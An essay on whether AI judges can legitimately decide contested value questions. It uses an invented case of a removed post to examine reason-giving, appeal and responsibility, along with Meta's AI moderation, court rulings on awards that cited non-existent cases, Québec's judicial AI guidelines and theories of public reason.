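# Reasons, appeals and responsibility when AI judges rather than people decide questions of value

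## What a value verdict is and what is asked of whoever gives it

A value verdict is a decision that settles a case by applying or weighing contested moral or political values, rather than by finding facts alone. A court gives one when it decides whether a punishment is out of proportion to the crime, and so does a school board when it decides whether a novel is fit for the classroom. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now also produce such verdicts, and companies have begun to act on them.

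Many people think that humans should keep deciding contested questions of value. Some think so because they expect an AI system to decide badly. Another objection concerns legitimacy, the right to decide for others, and would apply even if the system decided very well. On this view, anyone who settles a contested question for someone else must justify the verdict in terms that person can accept, be open to question and appeal, and answer for the outcome. Its proponents doubt that an AI system can meet these demands. In November 2026, the heads of the AI companies took up a version of this dispute. Some staff at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, favoured ceding authority to superintelligent systems, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Executives at Meta and OpenAI defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario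 Amodei, replied that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

### A removed post

An invented case helps to separate the issues. A social media platform bans posts that demean religious groups and has an AI judge enforce the rule. A user writes a post calling a religious slaughter rite cruel. The AI judge removes the post, and the user objects.

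The judge needs some facts here, such as who wrote the post, which rite it refers to, and perhaps how long the animal stays conscious after the cut. Evidence could settle each of these, but they don't determine whether the post breaks the rule. To decide that, the judge has to take a position on whether condemning a practice demeans the people who hold it sacred, and on how much harsh criticism of religion believers should have to put up with in a public forum. An animal-welfare campaigner and a believer could agree on every fact about the rite and still disagree about the removal.

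The written rule does not make the verdict a factual finding, because applying the word "demean" requires the same disputed judgment. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes 2026), a paper on what the record of a decision should contain, calls a claim "unsettled" when neither inspecting the object nor mechanically applying an agreed rule decides it. The term covers more than value verdicts, since a claim can also be unsettled because evidence is missing or conflicting. Better evidence might settle claims of that kind, but it probably would not settle whether the slaughter post demeans.

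Some decisions that look purely factual also involve value choices. Some courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which is a question of fact. But somebody has to choose how many harmless people the software may wrongly flag in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that reasonable people will make that choice differently, because it depends on how they weigh the damage of imprisonment against the safety of the community.

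### How a language model comes to give verdicts

An AI judge is an AI system, usually a large language model, whose output somebody uses as a verdict on a person's case or on another model's answer. A language model takes in text and produces more text in small pieces, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from everything before it. To use the model as a judge, the platform writes an instruction containing the rule, adds the post, and asks for one of a few labels, such as "keep" or "remove". Ordinary software then acts on the label.

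The output is a verdict because of how people use it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that most so-called decision tools produce recommendations, which a person can follow or ignore. In the invented case, no person reviews the label before the removal. Where a moderator approves every label without looking, the difference between a recommendation and a verdict is mostly formal.

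The same arrangement works for other tasks. A model can draft an award in an arbitration, a private procedure that ends in a binding ruling. It can also grade another model's answer, by scoring it or picking the better of two, and developers use such grades to train new models. Grading differs from moderation in a way that matters for legitimacy. When a post is removed, the verdict settles the case of a particular person, the decision subject, who can object. A graded answer has no decision subject, although everyone who later uses the trained model may be affected.

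Operators can ask for the label alone, which leaves no text to inspect except the verdict. They can also have the model write out its reasoning first. That reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the label, but it may not accurately describe everything that did. Or they can ask for reasons after the label, when those reasons can no longer influence it. The post's author might not be able to tell whether the reasons were written before or after the label.

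Real platforms are not far from the invented one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was testing moderation tools built on large language models in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that by June AI of some kind did about half of the company's content review, and that the share was due to grow. Meta's own announcement of the change (2026) emphasized scams and illegal content, where decisions usually depend more on facts than on values, which makes them an easier test than political and religious speech.

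### Being right and being entitled to decide

Suppose the best possible human panel, with experts on the religion and on animal welfare and unlimited time, would also have removed the post. Then the AI judge was as accurate as anyone could reasonably ask. The post's author could still ask what entitles the AI to make the decision.

Stone and Mittelstadt build their account of legitimacy around that question. They borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may hold a power, how the holder should exercise it, and what ends it may serve. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how a power is exercised, so they do not establish that a particular decider may exercise it at all. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine someone with an excellent investment record whose friend spends impulsively and likes risky bets. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does,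 but has no right to manage it.

The example is persuasive partly because the money belongs to the friend, who can be left alone with it. On a shared platform that bans posts demeaning religious groups, somebody has to decide which posts do so. The example therefore shows that competence alone does not give anyone the right to decide, but not that an AI judge has less of a right than a human moderator working for the same company. The author could also put her question to the expert panel.

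Joseph Raz and some other philosophers hold that, roughly, a power is legitimate if it serves the right ends and no feasible alternative would serve them better. On this view, an AI judge could gain the right to decide by deciding better than anyone else. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that even when the results are good, people can still object to being ruled by a party they did not agree to. Good results may make it permissible, all things considered, to let an illegitimate power act. Their example is the law against murder in apartheid South Africa, which was worth enforcing although the regime had no right to rule.

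The author accepted the terms of service, but that is weak consent if she does not know that a model judges her posts or if she needs the platform for her living, because consent requires information and reasonable alternatives. The platform may do better to argue that it already had the right to enforce its own rules. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing legitimate powers need no new permission, but they think automation creates a new relationship when it brings in a new party or changes the power itself. If the platform rents its model from an outside company whose training choices help determine what counts as demeaning, that company gains a share of a power over users that nobody gave it.

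Neither performance figures nor polls can settle this question. In November 2026 Meta said that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10 percent more violations (statement reproduced in Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). But *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that employees said the tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Even if Meta's average is correct, mistakes can be counted only against a correct reading of the rules, and the two sides disagree about how to read them in the case of the slaughter post. Polls measure whether the public believes a decider is legitimate, and Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people may grant automated systems too much legitimacy because the systems seem objective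 and because people stop questioning what they use every day.

### Three demands, and how they come apart

The demands on a decider resemble a definition of accountability by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, which Brandes quotes. An actor owes a forum an explanation and justification of its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the removed post, this comes to the following:

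- **Justify.** The author receives reasons why her post counts as demeaning. Whether these must be reasons that all reasonable people could accept, a requirement known as public reason, is a further dispute.
- **Be open to challenge.** She can contest the removal on grounds that may overturn it, for instance that she attacked a practice and not the people who follow it.
- **Answer for it.** Someone owes her a reply and, if the removal was wrong, has to bear blame or a sanction or put the damage right.

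Bovens uses "accountability" for the whole relationship. It is clearer to keep that word for exposure to blame, sanction or a duty to repair, and to use "answerability" for owing a reply to those who can properly ask for reasons.

A decider can meet any two of these demands and fail the third. For example, the author might get a form notice without reasons, but then have an independent board hear her complaint, restore her post and make the platform compensate her. She would have had her challenge and her remedy without learning why anyone thought her words demeaning. Jury trials in many countries are a little like this, because juries convict without giving reasons and a higher court can quash the conviction.

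Even if the platform sends her two careful pages of reasons, signed by a head of policy who would lose his job over a bad mistake, nothing she says can change the decision if it is final. An appeal that exists in name only may not help much either. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that wrongly banned Meta users often had no recourse except to more AI.

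Or the reasons may be decent and the appeal may succeed, but only after the vote on slaughter law that the post was meant to influence. The author asks who will make up for the lost weeks. The platform refers her to the company that built the model, which refers her back. One of them may be dodging responsibility, or neither may meet the conditions for it, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

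It is not obvious that these demands bear on legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt place transparency and avenues for contestation among the questions of how a decider should use power, and they deny that answering those questions well establishes who may hold it. According to Brandes's summary, the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer treat justifiability and contestability as the key requirements for the legitimacy of algorithmic decision systems. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Stone and Mittelstadt grant that a power can come with conditions on its use, and that a holder who breaks them acts without authority. An AI judge that fails the demands could therefore lose a right to decide, even if meeting them would not be enough to give it one.

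### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a verdict came about, while a justification gives reasons why someone should accept it. Henin and Le Métayer drew this distinction for automated decisions. In their version, as Tajouri and colleagues report it, an explanation is descriptive. It gives the person who asks knowledge about the system and refers only to the system itself. A justification is normative and appeals to something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm.

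Tajouri and colleagues show the difference with a loan. A model estimates the risk that an applicant will fail to repay, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. A standard technique called SHAP divides an applicant's score into a base value and a contribution from each feature. For an applicant with a low income, two recent defaults and a stable job, the sum is

0.4 (base) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (defaults) − 0.1 (job) = 0.8,

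which is above the cut-off. This explains the refusal, and in some detail. An applicant who understands every term can still ask why the cut-off lies where it does, or why old defaults should count against someone who has since repaid. To answer, the lender has to give reasons of another sort: that the policy protects borrowers from debts they cannot carry, say, and that the cut-off balances access to credit against that danger.

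An explanation for removing the slaughter post might be that the word "cruel" next to the name of a religious rite pushed the model strongly towards "remove". Even if true, that would give the post's author no reason to accept the removal. A justification would have to argue that her sentence expresses contempt for believers, or that the rule should protect sacred practices as well as persons. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that to contest a decision, people need to see its rationale as well as how the system works.

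Henin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must cite an external norm, but Tajouri and colleagues disagree. They see justification as part of an exchange of arguments that aims for the recipient's reasoned agreement that the decision is legitimate, even when the outcome goes against her. This view suits cases where the norm itself is in question, as it is with the post. They acknowledge the risk that a decider can offer reasons because the recipient is likely to accept them. In their example, an employer screens out applicants from poorer districts and says that it hires nearby to support the local economy. That reason might justify a hiring policy, but it is not this employer's actual reason.

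European law requires explanations more readily than justifications. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit duty to justify in either the EU's data protection regulation or its AI Act. But under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post must state the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it. Platforms seem to fall short of this in practice. Brandes took 25 statements of reasons, from 25 platforms, from the EU's public database, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, and the notices that users received may have been fuller than the database entries. The woman who wrote the slaughter post would learn from a notice like those 18 which rule the platform had applied, but not why it thought her words demeaned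 anyone.

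## Why a decider owes reasons, and whether they must be its own

Suppose the platform adds a sentence to its notice saying that the post demeans believers because it describes a practice they hold sacred as cruel. The post's author may disagree, and her post stays down. But she can use this reason in ways she could not use the bare verdict, and by giving it the platform has slightly constrained itself.

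### What a reason commits the decider to

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the verdict it supports. The verdict "remove this post" applies to one post, while the reason "it calls a sacred practice cruel" applies to every post that does so, whatever the practice and whoever wrote it. A statement as narrow as the verdict, such as "because it is this post", would not be a reason. So anyone who gives a reason commits, at least provisionally, to deciding the other cases it covers in the same way or explaining why they differ. Courts make law this way. Emily Sherwin notes in a discussion of Schauer's work that modern judges lay down general rules by openly stating principles from which later outcomes follow.

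Next week the AI judge receives a post that calls infant circumcision cruel, another in which a believer calls her own community's slaughter rite cruel, and a third about bullfighting. The stated reason covers the first two posts. If the platform wants to keep the believer's post, it needs a further reason, perhaps that people cannot demean a religion they belong to, and that reason will cover other posts too. The stated reason doesn't cover the bullfighting post unless bullfighting's followers count as holding it sacred, and someone will certainly claim that they do. The author of the removed post can search for posts that the platform kept although its reason covers them. If she finds many, she has an argument for getting hers restored.

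Human judges have several motives to honour such a commitment. Lawyers remember what the judges wrote, higher courts read it, and colleagues notice contradictions. A language model handles each post separately, and its input doesn't include the reasons it gave for earlier posts unless the operator adds them. The same model with the same instruction will tend to label similar posts alike, but it would do that even if it had never produced a reason. Small changes in wording can also change the label, and the operator may replace the model overnight.

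A platform could connect past reasons to new decisions by keeping a file of those reasons, having software add the relevant ones to the instruction for each new post, and sending conflicts to a person. It could also do something few courts can, which is to test a proposed reason on a hundred thousand old posts before adopting it and see which would be removed. The commitment would then have some force, but it would be the platform's commitment, since the platform decides whether to keep the file.

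Commitment also carries a risk. According to Sherwin, Schauer worried that judges who make rules while deciding one concrete dispute are prone to cognitive biases, so a rule made for a vivid case may fit other cases badly. A platform that tied millions of later verdicts to a sentence generated for one complaint would run that risk on a much larger scale.

### What people can do with reasons

Schauer's argument concerns everyone whose case comes later, while Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, gave more attention to the person in front of the official. In his work on reasoned administration, he argued that officials who use power without giving reasons treat people as objects of that power rather than as people who can think about it for themselves. Reasons also help courts and the public check that officials are pursuing the purposes the legislature set. The argument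 from respect explains why a notice that says only "removed" can offend even when the removal is right. It is less clear how the argument applies to an AI judge, because a reason shows respect partly through the trouble somebody took to address the other person, and a platform that generates ten thousand explanations an hour takes little trouble over each one.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* relies less on the decider's attitude than on what people can do with the information. It starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to put one's interests and values to those who make the rules, to plan one's conduct under the rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. People need these abilities most in hierarchical institutions that they cannot reasonably avoid. Private institutions can qualify if they hand out goods that matter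 for justice, so a platform on which the post's author earns her living might count, but a hobby forum probably would not.

For Vredenburgh, an interest grounds a right to explanations only if it is weighty and under threat, explanations would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden of providing them is tolerable. On the second condition, she discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that Kyle would have done the same with a different father, because most people cannot tell from a piece of evidence that a decider has used an objectionable criterion. They need to know why the decider thought the evidence relevant. Learning that the word "cruel" raised her score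 would leave the post's author in much the same position as Kyle, not knowing why the decider thought the word relevant.

To keep the burden tolerable, Vredenburgh asks the decider to state only the relevant rule and the main reasons why it was appropriate to apply it. A justification that every citizen should find reasonable is a further demand. The information can come from experts whom people can consult for free, and it usually need not include the motives behind the particular decision. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Anyone who knows the method can see, without finding out what an official was thinking, that it will credit seasonal workers with income in weeks when they had none.

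The example favours Vredenburgh's argument because the fault lay in the general method. In the slaughter post case, the published rule may be good and the dispute may be only about whether it fits. She does ask for reasons why the application was appropriate, but a free expert who was not involved could only explain why someone might have applied the rule that way. That may be enough if the post's author wants to know how to argue, but not if they want to know what happened.

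Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari defend a principle of publicity, under which a public authority must base its decision on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the individual case, and the people affected must have access to those reasons. They build on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that justice requires authorities to treat people as equals and people to be able to see that they do, because people disagree about justice and are biased in their own favour. A judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin has therefore done wrong, and so has an officer who fines a driver because sports cars are statistically associated with speeding.

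Machine learning seems to do badly by this standard, because a system that sorts people by their resemblance to earlier cases gives a reason of the sports-car kind, and its workings are hard to inspect. But Beckman and his co-authors had in mind mainly systems that attach a category to a person. A language model can write a paragraph that applies the rule on demeaning posts to the words of this post, which is the form of reason they ask for, though the paragraph may not name what actually produced the label. Beckman and his co-authors also allow an authority to use automation that gives no reasons, if it decided to do so publicly and for stated reasons, and if the bodies that hear appeals do not automate their own work. So the reasons may come from the institution that chose the machine.

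### People who decide without giving reasons

If legitimacy always required the decider to give reasons, many human verdicts would be illegitimate, including those of most juries. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights examined unreasoned jury verdicts in *Taxquet v Belgium* in 2010. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet over the murder of the politician André Cools by answering yes to a few short questions. The Grand Chamber held that the right to a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand why they convicted him. The judge's directions on the law and evidence, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal can all help with this. Taxquet won because the questions about him did not show which facts had persuaded the jurors, and Belgian law gave him no ordinary appeal against their findings.

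Other features of a jury partly make up for its not giving reasons. The jurors come from the community by lot, hear the evidence in open court, and have to persuade one another. Schauer's argument also applies only weakly to a jury, which disbands after one case, whereas the AI judge will decide thousands more.

Voters don't explain themselves either, and the secret ballot protects their silence. In 1893 Swiss voters approved a ban on slaughtering animals without stunning them first, and none had to disclose whether they were motivated by concern for animals or hostility to Jews. Such silence is usually acceptable because each voter has an equal share in the decision, has to live under the result, and can try to reverse it later. For a minority that loses every time, this may be a poor substitute for reasons, and the Swiss vote illustrates why constitutions limit what majorities can do.

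In arbitration, the parties' consent can take the place of reasons. Commercial arbitrators in the United States often issue an award without reasons unless the parties have asked for them. Parties can also consent to the use of AI. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a service that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for small construction disputes without witnesses. An AI tool summarizes the submissions, the parties check the summary, and the tool drafts an award that a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalizes.

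An AI judge on a social media platform has few of these substitutes. It has no share in the community's vote, it does not live under its own verdicts, and users who clicked through the terms of service barely consented, if at all. The platform could imitate a jury by having several models vote, but models trained on similar text may well have the same blind spots, and a vote among them would hide this.

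A more promising substitute is repetition, which no jury can offer. The platform could let outsiders run the AI judge on the same post with the name of the religion changed, or publish the judge's labels for a large set of test posts. That would give users part of what Christiano asks for, because they could see whether the system treats different faiths alike. It would do less to meet Mashaw and Vredenburgh's demand. A model could consistently remove harsh criticism of every religion, and someone whose post was removed would still not know why anyone should draw the line there. An AI judge probably needs reasons more than a jury does, because so little else supports its authority.

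### An award that cited imaginary cases

All this leaves open who has to supply the reasons. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (April 2026), the Superior Court of Québec had to decide what follows when the person the parties chose as their decider apparently let a machine decide instead.

A care provider called Osman claimed about 1.2 million dollars from a public health authority. Their agreement allowed 90 days for written notice of a dispute. The authority refused payment in 2021, and the notice came almost three years later. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim in August because the notice was late.

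Osman and its association asked the court to annul the award, arguing that Québec law forbids contracts from shortening the normal three-year limit for bringing a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a court reviewing an arbitral award may not reconsider the merits. Even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stands, so Osman would have lost if Jeanniot had merely been wrong.

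In the award, Jeanniot cited a legal scholar's article that nobody could find. He cited three court decisions in support of strict contractual deadlines, but their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. He also cited an arbitration involving a Montréal hospital, which a Québec legal publisher confirmed did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline set by statute, not by contract. These citations were the only authority for the award's own legal reasoning, and his other citations appeared where he summarized the parties' positions.

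The court inferred from this, on the balance of probabilities and without an admission or expert evidence, that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his duty to check the result. A run of plausible but imaginary references does point to the use of a language model, but it does not show that the model decided the case. Jeanniot could have concluded for himself that a notice almost three years late was too late, and then asked a chatbot for authorities to support him. That would still have been a serious failure to check, but not quite a decision by a machine.

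The court gave several grounds for requiring arbitrators to write their own reasons. The parties choose their arbitrator, here from a list of ten, and can expect that person to decide. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, partly so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion. Writing reasons also tests the decision, and Justice Sheehan cited an earlier remark by the Court of Appeal that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. He added the maxim that whoever decides must hear, which follows from the right to a hearing, because a party who speaks to one person while another decides has not really been heard.

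He also accepted that arbitrators may use clerks, research assistants and translators, and may consult colleagues, provided that they keep responsibility for the drafting. A wrong reference or the use of AI as a drafting tool does not by itself invalidate an award. A court must weigh how serious the breach was and how far it affected the award. Where a court can review the merits, as on an ordinary appeal, a correct decision might stand despite the breach. In this case the imaginary authorities were central, and the court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

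The court was less convincing when it remarked, as background, that computer programs follow fixed logic to a predetermined result and that AI generally cannot consider human values. The description of fixed logic fits older rule-based software but not language models, which readily produce arguments about values. That does not entitle them to decide, but an objection based on rigidity does not apply to them.

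### False law with the right result

Three months later, judges of the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg faced a similar problem in *FJL v TGO* (2026). A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, ruled against him and ordered that the children stay at the school while he appealed. When the father challenged this second order, his lawyers identified eleven discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations joined passages from different cases. In several paragraphs, the acting judge had relied on a case against Volkswagen that did not exist.

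All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two thought it correct and saw no need to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman, writing separately, called AI the most plausible explanation for the imaginary case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, since nobody had yet heard his side. She sent her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers so that it could investigate.

Opperman raised two separate complaints. She wrote that law must be verifiable, meaning that other people can find it and check it, and that the names of non-existent cases are not law. She also wrote that if a machine had been the true decider, she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a hearing before a court. The facts of the case supported only the first complaint. To deal with it, she applied real law to the school dispute afresh and reached the same result. The father therefore received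 reasons based on real law, but from Opperman rather than from the judge who had first ruled against him.

The Québec court could not have repaired the award in this way, because the law barred it from deciding the merits. That difference in power may explain the different outcomes better than any disagreement about AI. India's Supreme Court has been stricter than either court. In a July 2026 ruling that Opperman quotes, it declared that a decision tainted by fake AI-generated precedents is no decision at all, whether or not they affected the result. Such a rule may deter careless judges, but in a case like the father's it would undo a sound order about where two children go to school because of errors that another judge could correct.

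### What would remain if the citations were correct

Whether a judge's reasons are correct is a separate question from whether they are his own. He could invent a precedent without a computer's help, or sign a flawless opinion that someone else wrote. In *ARIHQ*, the false citations were both the evidence that Jeanniot had delegated the decision and much of the harm, since a party could reasonably think that he would have reconsidered if he had looked the cases up.

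How much harm false citations do depends on what citations are for. Jeanniot relied on what courts had supposedly held, so without those holdings he loses much of his support. He would lose little under a view Schauer (2008) describes as common among sophisticated lawyers, that citing authorities is little more than decoration for reasons that stand without it. A judge who claims to follow the law also tells the losing party that others have had to accept the same rule. If the precedents are imaginary, that claim is false, even if the rule is sensible.

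Real authority existed for something close to Jeanniot's result. When Justice Sheehan rejected Osman's first argument, he relied on a Court of Appeal decision that upheld a contractual duty to give notice within 120 days. If Jeanniot's software had found that case and quoted it accurately, there would be no complaint about false reasons. Commentators disagree about what objection would remain. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that the court annulled the award because the arbitrator wrote his reasons with AI assistance. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, using AI in drafting would not by itself have been enough to annul the award if the arbitrator had verified the authorities.

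The second reading fits the limits that the court set, but it assumes that the arbitrator did the checking. Suppose Jeanniot had signed the draft unread and the citations had happened to be right. The court's grounds for forbidding delegation would all still apply. The parties chose him, he did not test the decision by writing it, and whoever or whatever decided had not heard them. But there would be no proof of the delegation, which the imaginary cases provided. As language models make fewer such mistakes, courts will find this kind of delegation harder to detect.

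Québec's courts have since adopted rules that apply whether or not the AI makes mistakes. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), a newspaper's report in March that a Québec judge had cited non-existent cases helped make the rules urgent. Some judges were already trying AI agents in their work. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) involved 22 volunteer judges, about 11 percent of that court's bench, and ran from December 2025 to March 2026.

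The joint guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, date from 31 August 2026 and make recommendations to the province's judges, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal. Judges should not use generative AI to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft any part of the reasoning that justifies it. Under strict conditions, they may use it for tasks such as a purely descriptive summary of a document. A tool may help report what a witness said, but selecting what is relevant or credible belongs to the judge alone. Judges can use an optional checklist to check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool. The judge remains responsible for everything and may not blame the software for an error.

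Under these guidelines, a judge should not use an AI-drafted justification even if every line of it is correct. Some of the grounds for this are temporary, such as the lack of a secure tool approved by the courts, but others are meant to last. The courts regard judging as an exclusively human act and hold that generative AI has no judgment or conscience and is not accountable in any way. In *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), which announced the guidelines, the four chief judges add that generative AI cannot do even part of the judging.

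Courts have long been less strict about human help. Milo recalls that in 1999, as a trainee lawyer, he drafted an arbitrator's award, following the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then revised it substantially. The losing company found out from the bill and went to court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award, because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role and what mattered was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. Under that test, a decider need not write every word, but he must have made up his mind on the issues and adopted the reasons as his own. It is hard to see why a language model's draft should fail the test when a trainee's draft passes. The risk of deferring to a fluent draft may well be greater with a model, but if that is the objection, the answer might be safeguards rather than a ban.

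Delegation also doesn't explain what might be wrong in the case of the removed post. Jeanniot was supposed to decide and apparently let a machine do it, whereas the platform openly appointed the AI judge. If the model produces both the label and the reasons, they have the same source. The maxim is even an objection to some human involvement. If a moderator signs removals without reading the posts, the person who nominally decides has heard nobody, while the model has at least had the post as input. The maxim doesn't settle whether such a signature makes anyone answerable.

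Whether a decider should have to give its own reasons therefore depends on what the reasons are for. If the post's author mainly needs material for a challenge, Vredenburgh's free expert could supply much of it. If she wants the next post like hers to be treated the same way, the reasons have to bind whoever controls the next verdict, which on a platform is the company. The company could adopt a paragraph that a model wrote, if it then applied that paragraph to the circumcision post and to the believer who criticized her own community's rite.

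## Must the reasons be ones that others can accept?

Even if a platform gives a reason, adopts it as its own and applies it consistently, the author of the slaughter post might still have a complaint. Suppose the reason is that God commanded the rite, so nobody may call it cruel, and the author does not believe in God. She can understand the reason and predict from it which other posts will be removed, but it gives her no grounds for accepting the removal of her own.

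Many political philosophers think that such a reason cannot justify power over her even if it is true. On their view, called public reason, a rule must be justifiable to everyone it binds, by ideas that they accept or would accept under somewhat idealized conditions. As Jonathan Quong explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, this standard lies between the more familiar ones of consent and truth. People need not have agreed to the rule, but it is not enough for the rule to be correct.

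### Rawls and Forst

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. He observed that free institutions normally produce many conflicting religious and moral outlooks, or "comprehensive doctrines", and that reasonable people go on holding them. Under his principle of legitimacy, people therefore exercise political power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would give for their action are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might also reasonably accept those reasons. The second condition requires more than reasons others can understand. Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead, but had no reason to accept Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen.

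Rawls also thought that officials have a duty of civility to explain their positions on fundamental questions in terms of a conception of justice that others could find reasonable. The duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech. Public reason applies most strictly to judges. It covers only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and Rawls exempted "media of any kind".

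The German philosopher Rainer Forst starts from a more general idea, that every person has a right to justification. On his view, nobody may impose a norm on others unless it rests on reasons that they could not reject reciprocally and generally. Reciprocity means that people may not claim privileges they deny to others or assume that everyone shares their values, and generality means that they may not ignore the objections of anyone affected. Because the right belongs to persons and not only to citizens facing a state, whether a platform counts as media matters less for Forst. He also insists that people should take part in making justifications as well as receive them, so a clever decider cannot simply work out for them what they ought to accept.

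### The removed post under two versions of the test

Philosophers who accept public reason disagree about whether everyone must have the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* calls those who require shared or accessible reasons consensus theorists, and those who also allow unshared reasons convergence theorists. Quong defends a consensus view, while Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend convergence. The difference affects what the platform may say about the slaughter post. It might offer any of these justifications:

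- God commanded the rite.
- Animals have no moral standing, so no way of killing them is cruel.
- Advertisers dislike quarrels about religion.
- Believers should be able to take part in public discussion without others treating them as inferior.

On the consensus view, the appeal to God fails because it depends on a doctrine that reasonable people reject. The secular claim about animals fails for the same reason, since Rawls treated secular moral doctrines the same way as religious ones. The platform would also be barred from restoring the post on the ground that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. The advertisers' preferences may be a good enough reason for a company to change its logo, but the post's author, as an equal, has no reason to accept them as grounds for limiting what she says about a public question.

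Everyone can accept the appeal to believers' equal standing as a reason, but it may be too weak. The author can answer that she criticized a practice and not its followers, and that everyone can also value the freedom to criticize practices. Rawls expected reasonable people to balance such values differently, so the consensus view may permit either outcome, as long as the platform weighs both values.

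Convergence theorists allow more reasons. Gaus argued that it makes sense to demand something of a person only if she has sufficient reason to comply, and that people with different justified beliefs have different reasons. A believer could accept a rule against demeaning religious groups because her faith forbids contempt for holy things, and an atheist could accept it because it protects atheists too. The claim that God commanded the rite is a good reason for the believer but no reason for the author.

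The platform must also justify the rule to her, and Gaus would have her compare it with having no rule on the matter. She may prefer a ban on demeaning groups to no ban, since campaigners receive a lot of abuse. But if the ban extends to criticism of practices, it stops her from criticising something she regards as a grave wrong, and she may reasonably think that worse than no rule. The removal is then not justified to her, because convergence gives more people a veto over a rule even as it makes reasons for the rule easier to find.

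Vallier regards the wider range of reasons as an advantage. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, he argues that a shared-reasons requirement discriminates against many communities of faith and threatens religious exemptions. Many countries, for example, require slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them but exempt religious slaughter. A believer wants the exemption because her religion requires the rite. A consensus theorist has to translate this reason into a claim about religious liberty, but a convergence theorist can count it without translation.

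The veto is hard to apply on platforms because it depends on what would happen if there were no rule. In a town square without rules, people say what they like. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, points out that a platform has no such natural default. Users can do only what somebody has designed the software to let them do, and the platform must rank posts even if it removes none. A believer could say that the platform already exercises a power that it must justify to her when it puts the slaughter post in her feed. If her objection counts as much as that of the post's author, each can veto the outcome that the other prefers.

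### The argument that AI verdicts need public reasons

Since Rawls was writing about constitutions, anyone who wants to hold AI judges to his test needs a further argument. One can assemble it from Lazar's work and from Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*:

1. An AI judge that settles disputes exercises power over the people involved.
2. Good results are not enough to justify such power. Someone with a right to it must use it, and must use it within limits.
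3. The people who authorize the power must be able to find out whether it meets these conditions.
4. To find out, they need an account of the rules, evidence and values behind the decisions.
5. Where reasonable people disagree about those values, the account must rest on standards that all of them could accept.

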